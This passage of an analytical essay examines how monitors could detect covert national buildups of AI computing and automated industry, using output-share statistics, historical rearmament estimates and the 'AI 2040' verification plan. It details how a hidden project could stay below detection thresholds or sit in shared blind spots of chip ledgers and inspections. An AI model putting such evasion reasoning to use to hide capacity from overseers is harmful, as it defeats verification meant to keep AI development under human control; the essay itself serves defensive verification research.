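after t years, where k is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so the larger country always grows faster. Suppose two countries start with 60% and 40% of world output and grow at continuous rates of 0.3 and 0.2 a year. The larger one has 69% after two years and 86% after three, although neither has hidden anything. The model can describe only an early phase, because the larger country's output becomes infinite after three years and four months.

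Davidson and Hadshar expect some acceleration in robot growth because manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience, and cheaper robots can multiply faster. Based on other industries, they guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

Trade and copying would hold a leading country back. If other countries trade with one another, they grow as a single bloc, and a bloc with 75% of world output would outgrow a country with 25%. Forethought therefore thinks a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain relative to the rest of the world would raise the US share from about 25% to about 70%.

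*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gives the most weight to the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology, since Japan and China both grew quickly by adopting technology that others had invented. The essay tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that the leaks would stop once AI systems, rather than people, held the important knowledge, and that even a small nation could then pull away with a head start of years, or perhaps months. Nobody can test either view yet.

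How easily technology spreads matters to monitors because copying would pull countries' shares back together. If technology spreads easily, a lasting rise in one country's share is unusual and deserves an explanation. If it does not, monitors should expect the leader's share to keep rising, so the rise is weak evidence of a hidden buildup.

Forethought also considers it plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would start with $1 trillion of machines and buildings, against $400 trillion elsewhere, and double these assets every month for nine months. Its share of the total would rise from 0.25% to 4% after four months and 56% after nine. A monitor who calculated shares once a year could miss the entire increase.

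### How far honest shares drift

Even when no country has a built-in advantage, shares wander. One country has a recession, another finds oil, and a third finishes its power plants a year early. Suppose that an honest actor's growth relative to everyone else varies randomly by v a year, and that one year's luck has no bearing on the next. Variances then add up, so the typical drift after t years is v√t. An outlier that gains d a year has gained dt by then. It stands k standard deviations out when dt equals kv√t, which happens after

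t = (kv / d)²

years. Both v and d are measured in logarithms of the actor's size relative to the rest, so 10 points means 0.1. The table uses a threshold of three standard deviations.

| Outlier's gain per year | Years until it stands out, if v is 10 points | Its growth relative to the others by then | Years until it stands out, if v is 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 36 | 6-fold | 144 |
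| 10 points | 9 | 2.5-fold | 36 |
| 22 points (150% growth against 100%) | 1.8 | 1.5-fold | 7 |
| 30 points | 1 | 1.35-fold | 4 |

The more slowly an outlier pulls ahead, the larger its lead by the time anyone can distinguish it from a lucky country. An actor that grows 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else takes 36 years to stand out, and by then it has grown sixfold relative to them. Waiting that long is no use if the economy is doubling every year or two.

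Shares have an advantage over national totals. The evidence from a constant 5 GW complex fades as the economy grows, but an outlier that keeps gaining d a year provides the same amount of evidence every year, however large the world economy becomes. This advantage depends on v staying small. A country that falls a year behind its rivals loses 3% relative to them when growth is 3%, but 29% when growth is 40%. I therefore expect v to rise with growth, and doubling v makes every wait four times as long.

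Monitors would also be watching many countries at once. With 200 honest countries, there is a 24% chance at any given check that at least one is more than three standard deviations above its expected share. Some honest countries are also genuinely outliers. Guyana's economy grew by 47% a year from 2022 to 2024 because of offshore oil, fast enough to cross the line in under a year even with v at 10 points. After a share alarm, monitors would still have to find out why the country is growing unusually fast.

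### German rearmament, 1933 to 1938

The longest record of share measures comes from estimates of military spending, which analysts usually express as a percentage of a country's output. Here the actor is the country's armed forces and the total is its economy. *Populo Spring 2019* (2019), an issue of a student journal, gives these figures for Germany, in billions of reichsmarks.

| | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 | 1936 | 1937 | 1938 |
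|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross national product | 59 | 67 | 74 | 83 | 93 | 105 |
| Military spending | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 17.2 |
| Military share | 3% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 13% | 17% |

The economy was recovering from the Depression and grew by about 12% a year, while military spending rose ninefold in five years. A monitor with these figures would have seen the military share double by 1934, far more than random drift would explain.

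Nobody outside the German government had these figures. *Bombers and Bread* (Chambon, 2026) reports that the government paid for much of the programme by what officials called the silent method, using Mefo bills that banks held as ordinary investments and that never appeared in the budget as military spending.

The shares that outsiders could calculate moved much less. Nathan (1944) found in *Germany's Expenditure for War* that tax receipts more than doubled between 1932–33 and 1938–39, but stayed near 23% of national income until the last of those years because income was also rising quickly. Total public revenue, including declared borrowing, rose from 32% of national income in 1933–34 to about 40% in 1937–38, then jumped to 53% in the last year before the war. Falling unemployment also let the government spend less on relief, which offset part of the rise in arms spending.

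Observers could attribute busy factories to the recovery rather than to rearmament. Fremdling and Staeglin (2016), in *The impact of work creation, rearmament, public and private investment on production*, place the low point of the slump in 1932, before Hitler took power, and find that rearmament had gathered pace by 1934. They estimate that rearmament and civilian job schemes together supported three to four million jobs in 1934 and 1935. Ritschl's *Deficit spending in the Nazi recovery, 1933–1938* finds that the military part was already larger than the civilian part in 1934. Someone who saw only the number of new jobs could not have distinguished those created by rearmament from those created by civilian schemes.

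The aircraft industry's share of industrial workers would have been more revealing. The industry employed about 3,200 people in 1932. By the end of 1937 it employed 126,656, roughly 2% of all industrial workers. Chambon also compares the 18 districts that had aircraft suppliers in 1933 with the rest of Germany's 358 districts. Like a share, this comparison removes the effect of the recovery common to all districts. Unemployment as a share of the population fell by 1.8 to 6 percentage points more in the supplier districts, depending on the method. But Chambon used a list of suppliers that the German statistics office had marked secret, and no foreign monitor could have counted on getting it.

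### What the British thought at the time

British observers in 1934 and 1935 often expected the economy to limit German rearmament. *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* (Purves, 1967) quotes a *Manchester Guardian* correspondent who wrote in April 1935 that rearmament was slowing because Germany could not ignore economic laws. German military spending rose by 80% the following year.

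Counting weapons worked better than reasoning from the economy, at least for purely military weapons. The Air Ministry believed that Germany had at least 127 aircraft suitable for military use at the start of 1933. A Foreign Office paper of February 1934 put the number at 338, including 62 under construction. Estimates of the civilian aircraft that Germany could convert for war varied far more. The Air Ministry estimated about 250, one member of Parliament said 1,099 in March 1934 and 1,800 in July, and Lord Rothermere's newspapers printed about 2,400. Monitors of an automated economy would have the same trouble with any factory that could switch from making tractors to making tanks.

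Estimates of total spending were largely guesswork. On 29 June 1936 a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that he could give no definite figure because Germany had published none, and the questioner complained of "numerous contradictory statements" (Hansard, 1936). *German Rearmament*, a newspaper report from April 1936, describes a claim by Winston Churchill, then a backbencher, that Germany had spent £800 million on war preparations in 1935, a figure based on sources he would not name and checked against others. When Churchill repeated the figure in July, the Chancellor, Neville Chamberlain, replied that he had no reason to think it "necessarily excessive", though it contained some conjecture (Hansard, 1936).

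At the official rate of about 12 marks to the pound, Churchill's £800 million was 9.6 billion marks, or 13% of German output. The later figure is 6 billion marks, or 8%, though Churchill also counted indirect preparations such as strategic roads. An error of that size would ruin most of the methods described so far, but it hardly mattered here because both shares were far above the 3% of 1933.

Historians disagree about how well the government did overall. Purves concludes that the government was well informed and usually closer to the truth about the air force than the press or Parliament. Wark argues in *The Ultimate Enemy* that intelligence agencies first badly underestimated German rearmament and then wildly overestimated it. Wark's account probably deserves more weight because it draws on many unpublished archives, whereas many of the government's papers were still closed when Purves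 wrote.

Even with hindsight, estimates of German rearmament spending vary widely. Hitler said in 1939 that Germany had spent 90 billion marks on armaments. Nathan subtracted civilian spending from public revenue and got about 75 billion, excluding secret loans, while the historian Roger Moorhouse, in *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament*, gives over 60 billion. Moorhouse has the military share rising from 1% to 20%, a factor of 20, compared with less than 6 in the table above. Most of the difference between those two factors comes from the starting share. The growth rate of a buildup that begins from almost nothing is very uncertain, so monitors should trust the level it has reached more than its growth rate.

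### The CIA's estimates of the Soviet burden

In Germany the total was reasonably well known and the military part was hidden. For the Soviet Union, American analysts could see much of the military part but struggled to price it. The CIA counted troops, ships and missiles and multiplied the counts by estimated rouble prices. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, a press critique, says that until 1976 the agency's figures showed the military share of Soviet output falling from about 12% in the mid-1950s to about 6% in the mid-1970s.

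In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of the current share, while barely changing its count of Soviet forces, because it had concluded that Soviet arms cost far more roubles than it had assumed. The revised estimates showed a roughly flat share instead of a long decline, so anyone who had relied on the earlier figures would have been wrongly reassured. The error was as large as the gain an outlier makes in seven years at 10 points a year. Britain revised its estimate at about the same time, to 11–12% of output, as the defence secretary told Parliament that July (Hansard, 1976).

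The CIA's *Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* mentions frequent references to a "GNP paradox". The Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and supported military programmes at least as large, yet the two countries appeared to spend similar shares of their output on defence. At similar prices, a country with half the output and the same defence share could afford only half the forces. Cheap conscripts could explain part of the gap, but the paradox was already a good reason to distrust the estimated Soviet share.

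The revised share held steady while Soviet defence spending grew. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* estimates that defence took 11–12% of output throughout 1967 to 1977 on the American definition. Over the same decade, defence spending rose from 35–40 billion roubles to 53–58 billion at constant prices, an increase of almost half.

Later reports disagreed on whether the share had risen. In a report on spending in 1983, the CIA put the share at about 14% and called it roughly constant since 1965. In 1986 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that it had climbed from 12–14% in the early 1970s to 15–17% in the early 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. They also moved the start of a slowdown in military spending from 1976 back to 1974. The disputed rise in the share is about 2% a year. With v at 10 points,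 monitors would need about two centuries to distinguish a gain that slow from random drift.

The CIA also used a comparison that did not require an estimate of total Soviet output. It estimated what each side's military programmes would have cost in dollars in 1983: $235 billion for the Soviet Union and $204 billion for the United States. This comparison still depends on prices, but it is much closer to what a rival wants to know than military spending as a percentage of the other country's economy.

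### China's constant share

China's announced defence budget grew from about 121 billion yuan in 2000 to 1.67 trillion in 2024, an almost fourteenfold increase, or more than sixfold after inflation. It was about 1.2% of GDP in both years because the economy had grown by nearly the same factor. A warning system based on this share would have missed one of the largest military expansions of the period.

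The US Defense Department estimated that actual spending in 2024 was 40% to 90% higher than the announced budget. That would put the share at roughly 1.7% to 2.4%, but hidden spending would have pushed the share up over time only if it had grown faster than the rest of the economy.

The result depends on which total is used. At market exchange rates, China's GDP rose from about an eighth of America's in 2000 to almost two-thirds in 2024, growing about 7 points a year faster. By the drift formula, that difference would take 18 years to stand out with v at 10 points, but less than two with v at 3 points. The growth was public and had obvious civilian causes, so the alarm would have been poor evidence of China's intentions. China's neighbours could still have learned from it that a constant 1.2% of GDP was buying more and more military power relative to their own.

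| | Growth of output | Growth of military spending | Military share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933–1938 | 1.8-fold | 9-fold | 3% to 17% |
| Soviet Union, 1967–1977 | about 1.5-fold | about 1.5-fold | steady at 11–12% |
| China, 2000–2024 | 13-fold | 14-fold | steady at about 1.2% |

The share of output that a country spends on its forces measures how much effort it puts into them. Germany's share rose because the government was redirecting the economy towards war. China built up its forces while their share of output stayed roughly constant, and a country with an explosively growing economy could do the same in a fraction of the time. At 40% growth a year, a constant share buys almost fifteen times as much after eight years. By the turnpike theorem, a country could also keep its military share low until near the end of a buildup.

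### Relative power and fixed quantities

Shares, like indexed thresholds, are useful when the danger is that one side could overpower another. The total should then count only the forces that would fight each other, because a country with 5% of the world's arms may have most of the arms in its own region.

Shares are the wrong measure when a fixed quantity is enough to do the damage. Suppose that 25 GW of undeclared computing would be dangerous however much everyone else had. A builder with 1% of a 500 GW total has 5 GW. If the total grows by 40% a year and the builder keeps its 1% share, it passes 25 GW in just under five years. If it then stops at 25 GW, its share falls as the total keeps growing, so the danger appears to fade even though the builder still has 25 GW. Thresholds set relative to the largest AI training run have the same flaw.

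Many buildups would be dangerous in both ways. A large computing complex might help its owner outproduce a rival, and it might also be able to design a weapon that needs only a small laboratory. A falling share is reassuring only about the first danger.

### Shares need a trustworthy total

Suppose a country declares 100 GW of a world total of 500 GW and hides another 5 GW. Its true share is 105/505, or 20.8%. But if monitors calculate the total by adding up declarations, the hidden 5 GW is missing from both numbers. The country's share then comes out at 20%, and it stays there even if the hidden capacity doubles every year.

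An independent total changes the result, because hiding capacity then makes the country's share look smaller. If monitors know from fuel supplies or chip production that the world uses 505 GW, the country's declared share drops to 19.8%, and the declared shares of all countries add up to only 99%. Monitors can tell from the missing 1% that somebody has undeclared capacity, but not who. This comparison is a material balance and has the same weakness. If the independent total has an error of 2%, a gap of 1% is weak evidence of undeclared capacity.

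German rearmament showed up in national income because arms workers earned wages and spent them, even when the bills of exchange that paid for the work were kept out of the budget. An automated complex would employ almost nobody, and if it made its own machines and power, it might buy very little. It could therefore be missing from both national income and the defence budget.

Monitors who cannot trust the total can compare two rivals directly, as the CIA did with its dollar estimates. This cancels errors that affect both sides equally, such as a wrong factor for converting heat into megawatts, but missing capacity can still distort the comparison because one side may hide much more than the other. The comparison's accuracy therefore depends on how well monitors find sites on each side, and a country that admits inspectors will look stronger next to one that keeps them out.

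## Declarations, monitored zones and warning time

If two rivals declared every large site and let each other's inspectors in, neither would have to guess the other's strength from power or output figures. Monitors could then concentrate on finding undeclared sites.

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way), and they delay its creation until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this agreement but doesn't expect it to happen. The scenario does show what the group predicts would follow if it did.

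### Accounting for the chips

The plan is meant to work between two governments that expect each other to cheat. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to the scenario, explains that the two governments would begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips. The few makers of these chips are all in the United States, China or countries they strongly influence. The factories would ship only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides would check that they did.

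Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead monitors to many of the others. The scenario estimates that both governments together could locate 98.5% of existing chips. These chips would then move to licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each side's auditors could check what the other was doing. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. In their summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put its initial cost at less than $10 billion and say it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

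Auditors would have to inspect the work the chips do, because counting chips does not show what their owners use them for. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that coarse figures, such as the total computing used to train a model, reveal little about compliance.

### Too small to see in the total

At the start of 2029, the scenario's world has about 200 million H100-equivalents. In the branch where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000, according to the AI Futures Project's replies to readers. That is five times what Colossus 1 held in September 2024, but only 0.25% of the world's stock. If monitors compared the estimated total with the declared total and flagged gaps of three standard deviations, the typical error in the comparison would have to be below

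0.25% / 3 ≈ 0.08%

or about 167,000 H100-equivalents. Present estimates are nowhere near that accurate. Epoch AI's range for the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 1.3 million wide by itself. With the 2% error from the electricity example, a covert project would need more than 12 million H100-equivalents to stand out.

The covert project could also be larger than 500,000. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario quotes the group's estimate for a competent Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the agreement. The group estimates with 80% confidence that such an effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. The table shows how accurate the total would have to be in each case.

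| Hidden computing | Share of 200 million | H100-equivalents | Largest typical error that allows a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the authors' range | 0.1% | 200,000 | 0.03% |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 | 0.08% |
| Authors' median | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 0.25% |
| High end of the authors' range | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 0.47% |
| All chips that monitors fail to locate | 1.5% | 3 million | 0.5% |

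Waiting would not help. If the world's stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the same 500,000 would be less than 0.1% of it a year later. The plan therefore has to rely on chip ledgers, inspections and informants. An inspector can find an undeclared data centre without knowing the world total.

### A project that is hidden but slow

The AI Futures Project does not assume that monitors would find every covert project. Much of the plan's safety comes from how slowly such a project would advance. The authors estimate that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, goes 6 times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, 200 times what the covert project has. If the same rule held across so wide a gap, the slowdown would be

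6^(log₁₀ 200) ≈ 62

or between 18 and 120 at the ends of the range. A project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be about 26 times slower.

This stretches the rule a long way, and discoveries made elsewhere would help the covert project catch up. Alexander reports a less extreme result, in which the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. One reader asked the AI Futures Project why a covert project would take over ten years to do what an open race would finish in about one. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress, but that it was unsure how many new algorithms would leak. Because the plan makes research public, progress is meant to come mainly from more computing power, which a covert project cannot copy.

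They give the covert project less than a 10% chance of winning, because it would have to both stay hidden and advance fast enough, and they conclude that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog disagrees, arguing that a government might sign the agreement and cheat simply to slow its rival down. This is a good reason to expect someone to try, although it does not make a covert project more likely to succeed.

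Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, according to their list of open questions. Much of the uncertainty about the sixfold slowdown comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. Alexander also concedes that no agreement of this kind can work once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few such computers.

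### Keeping fast growth in known places

Controls on chips do not cover factories, robots and power plants, which would multiply quickly even under the agreement. According to a footnote in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, as quoted by a reader, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s despite severe limits on AI progress and robot production. That is about 70% a year, or a doubling about every 16 months.

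The plan would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor heavily. Alexander presents the zones as a way to stop one country from outgrowing another ninefold and to catch anyone misusing new technology. They would also make hidden capacity easier to detect, because the economy outside them would grow slowly and predictably.

Suppose that 400 GW of the earlier country's 500 GW load is inside zones, and that the 100 GW outside grows by 3% a year. A 2% error on the outside load is 2 GW, so a hidden 5 GW complex there raises the first reading by 2.5 standard deviations. Two readings combined reach 3.5 standard deviations. In the undivided country growing at 40%, all the readings monitors would ever take reached only 0.71 combined. Inside the zones, the total load would still be of little use and inspectors would have to check sites one at a time, but they would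 know where to look and have permission to enter.

The border of a zone is harder to monitor. People outside benefit from a zone only if its products leave, and some of those products could be used to build factories. Suppose the machines leaving the zones in the first year would draw 50 GW, and border inspectors count them with a 2% error, or 1 GW. If shipments grow by 70% a year for five years, the error grows to 14 GW. With zones, the error that grows in proportion to output would therefore arise at the border instead of in the national total, unless inspectors could track the machines individually.

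They would also need a way to compare the machines. The plan caps new computing capacity and lets companies trade permits, which works because chips can be measured in operations per second. The AI Futures Project has not found an equally natural measure for robots. A limit on the number of robots would count a machine that stacks boxes the same as one that builds other machines.

A cap would also help monitors because a register of permits could partly replace the growth forecast. Two countries that had agreed on 40% growth would not have to wonder whether the true figure was 45%. But a cap sets only the highest lawful level. If many honest projects finished late, as those in Texas did, the actual load would be below the cap, and an undeclared site could draw power without pushing the total over it. Monitors would therefore also need a record of which permitted sites were running.

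### Independent evidence and shared blind spots

Evidence from different methods is most useful when the methods fail for different reasons. One reader of the scenario, arguing for a stricter agreement that would dismantle the chip industry, guessed that espionage would be over 70% likely to uncover a covert project. Take that as a 30% chance of missing it. Suppose that a chip ledger would miss it half the time, and that a search of power records and satellite images would miss it 60% of the time. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three methods miss it is

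0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9%

None of the methods is very good, but together they find the project 91% of the time.

The result is much worse if they share a blind spot. Let q be the chance that a project is somewhere none of the methods can reach, perhaps because a government has refused all access. The chance of missing it is then

q + (1 − q) × m₁m₂m₃

where each m is a method's chance of missing a project outside the blind spot. If q is 20% and each method misses as many projects overall as before, the values of m are 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. All three methods together miss 22% of projects, more than twice as many as when their failures were independent. Adding ten more methods with the same blind spot could not bring this below 20%.

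Researchers have described six largely independent ways to verify agreements about AI, including security features built into chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them. These two complement each other because a fault in the chip need not affect the device. But both only check chips that monitors already know about, so neither can reveal a data centre full of unrecorded chips. Remote location checks let monitors check a chip without visiting it, but they have a similar limit, and every conclusion drawn from them depends on one secret key inside the chip staying secure. Chip ledgers, searches for unexplained power use and reports from insiders are better suited to finding undeclared sites.

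Automation would probably make insiders less useful, because fewer people would know about a hidden complex. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 63% if 1,000 people know and 5% if 50 do. The optimistic guess about espionage may therefore be too high for an automated complex, even though it could produce more than a complex with thousands of workers.

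Combining methods can also increase the number of false flags. If any one of three methods can raise a flag, and each wrongly flags 1% of sites, together they would wrongly flag about 1,600 of the 53,800 large sites in the earlier example, compared with 538 for one method. Monitors could therefore respond to any single flag with an inexpensive records check and save site visits for places where independent signs agree.

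### Deciding what an anomaly means

Critics of the plan point out that even with the best instruments, someone has to decide, often under great pressure, whether a gap in the chip count is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. Epoch AI's mistake about Oracle's chips was twice the size of the scenario's covert project. An official who treated that gap as proof of cheating would have made a false accusation.

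A single anomaly is seldom enough to justify drastic action. Suppose officials believe there is a 5% chance that a rival has a covert project. They then find a gap in the chip count that would appear 80% of the time if the project existed and 20% if it did not. The chance of a covert project rises to 17%. A second sign of the same strength raises it to 46%, and a third to 77%. These figures hold only if the signs are independent. Two reports based on the same faulty customs record count as one sign, so the chance should stay at 17%.

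The estimate of how much China could divert depends on the standard of evidence, because it covers chips diverted without *unambiguous* evidence. Monitors might have several suspicious signs and still count as having missed the project. If they acted on weaker evidence, they would catch more covert projects but also accuse more honest governments, and repeated false accusations could wreck the agreement that lets inspectors in.

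Officials may also explain away real warnings. A regulator may be too close to the companies it oversees, or a leader may not want to admit that an earlier approval was a mistake. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which combinations of signs trigger an inspection, so that nobody has to argue for one after the evidence appears. They would still have to decide what to do if the inspection found something.

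### Warning time in doublings

A flag is useful only if monitors still have time to respond. Warning time is the time left between a valid flag and the moment the hidden capacity becomes decisive. If the capacity is H at the time of the flag, becomes decisive at D, and doubles every d months, then

warning time = d × log₂(D / H)

Suppose a hidden project doubles every six months and would be decisive at 25 GW. Monitors would have about 14 months of warning if they flagged it at 5 GW, but about 8 if they flagged it at 10 GW.

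Governments need part of that time to confirm the flag, decide what to do, and act. The table shows how much a project grows while they do so.

| Project doubles every | Growth during a 3-month response | During 12 months | During 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% a year) | 1.01-fold | 1.03-fold | 1.06-fold |
| 2 years | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 year | 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
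| 6 months | 1.4-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 3 months | 2-fold | 16-fold | 256-fold |

At 3% growth, a slow response hardly matters. If a project doubles every six months and the response takes a year, the project quadruples in that time, so monitors would have to flag it by 6.25 GW to stop it before 25 GW. Under the earlier rule for the national load, they would not flag the complex until it reached 30 GW, leaving no warning time.

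Cutting the response from twelve months to six would help as much as detecting the project at half the size. In a fast-growing economy, speeding up the response may be easier than doubling the sensitivity of the instruments. Governments could negotiate inspection rights, train inspectors and agree on penalties before any flag appears.

In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, one critic described a fictional scenario that shows how a regulator could take months to act. A company introduces a training technique that may make AI less safe. The American regulator has 200 employees, who also handle complaints about everything from biased models to fish harmed by an ocean data centre. A month passes before a report suggests that the technique is dangerous, and another before the agency calls the president. By then other companies are already using it. An undeclared factory is easier to recognise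 than a risky training technique, and the critic trusts governments more to control physical objects. But a government would still have to convince its allies, and it would probably need several kinds of evidence first.

The critic adds that an agency can't easily more than double in size each year. If the number of sites grew faster than that, each employee would have more review work even if the government hired as fast as it could. Confirmation would then take longer just as each month of delay mattered more.

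The value of repeated searches also depends on the doubling time. If monitors have an independent 50% chance of finding a project each year, a project that doubles every year has a 6% chance of growing 16-fold before they find it. One that doubles every six months has a 25% chance, because it needs only two years. Repeating searches that all have the same blind spot may not help.

Joint control of new chips would give monitors more time even if it never revealed a covert project. A project that could not get new chips would have to rely on better software or on making its own chips, so its computing power would double much more slowly. Its computing power might shrink, since one reader of the scenario understands that most AI chips fail after about five years. Chip controls would not restrain an industrial complex that made its own machines. At Binder's rate of 0.79 a year, such a complex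 would double every ten and a half months, so it would more than double during a twelve-month response.

Declared capacity could also become dangerous if the agreement collapsed. Alexander notes that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. Davidson criticises the plan for adding "dry tinder", meaning large amounts of computing that governments could quickly redirect to forbidden research. Monitors would know where it was, but they might have little time to respond because governments wouldn't have to build anything. The plan would address this through mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy the other's computing if the agreement failed. That might deter a government from breaking the agreement, but it would give monitors no extra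 time to find a site they had missed.

The critic who wrote the sketch would rather dismantle the chip supply chain, and estimates that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years. A secret project that built robots and drones would then very likely stand out, because nobody else would have advanced robotics. The AI Futures Project replies that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage in a world full of declared chips, but might give a large advantage in a world that had destroyed most of its chips. Slower growth would therefore make hidden capacity easier to find but also more valuable to its owner. The AI Futures Project has modelled both effects and does not think it is obvious which would matter more.
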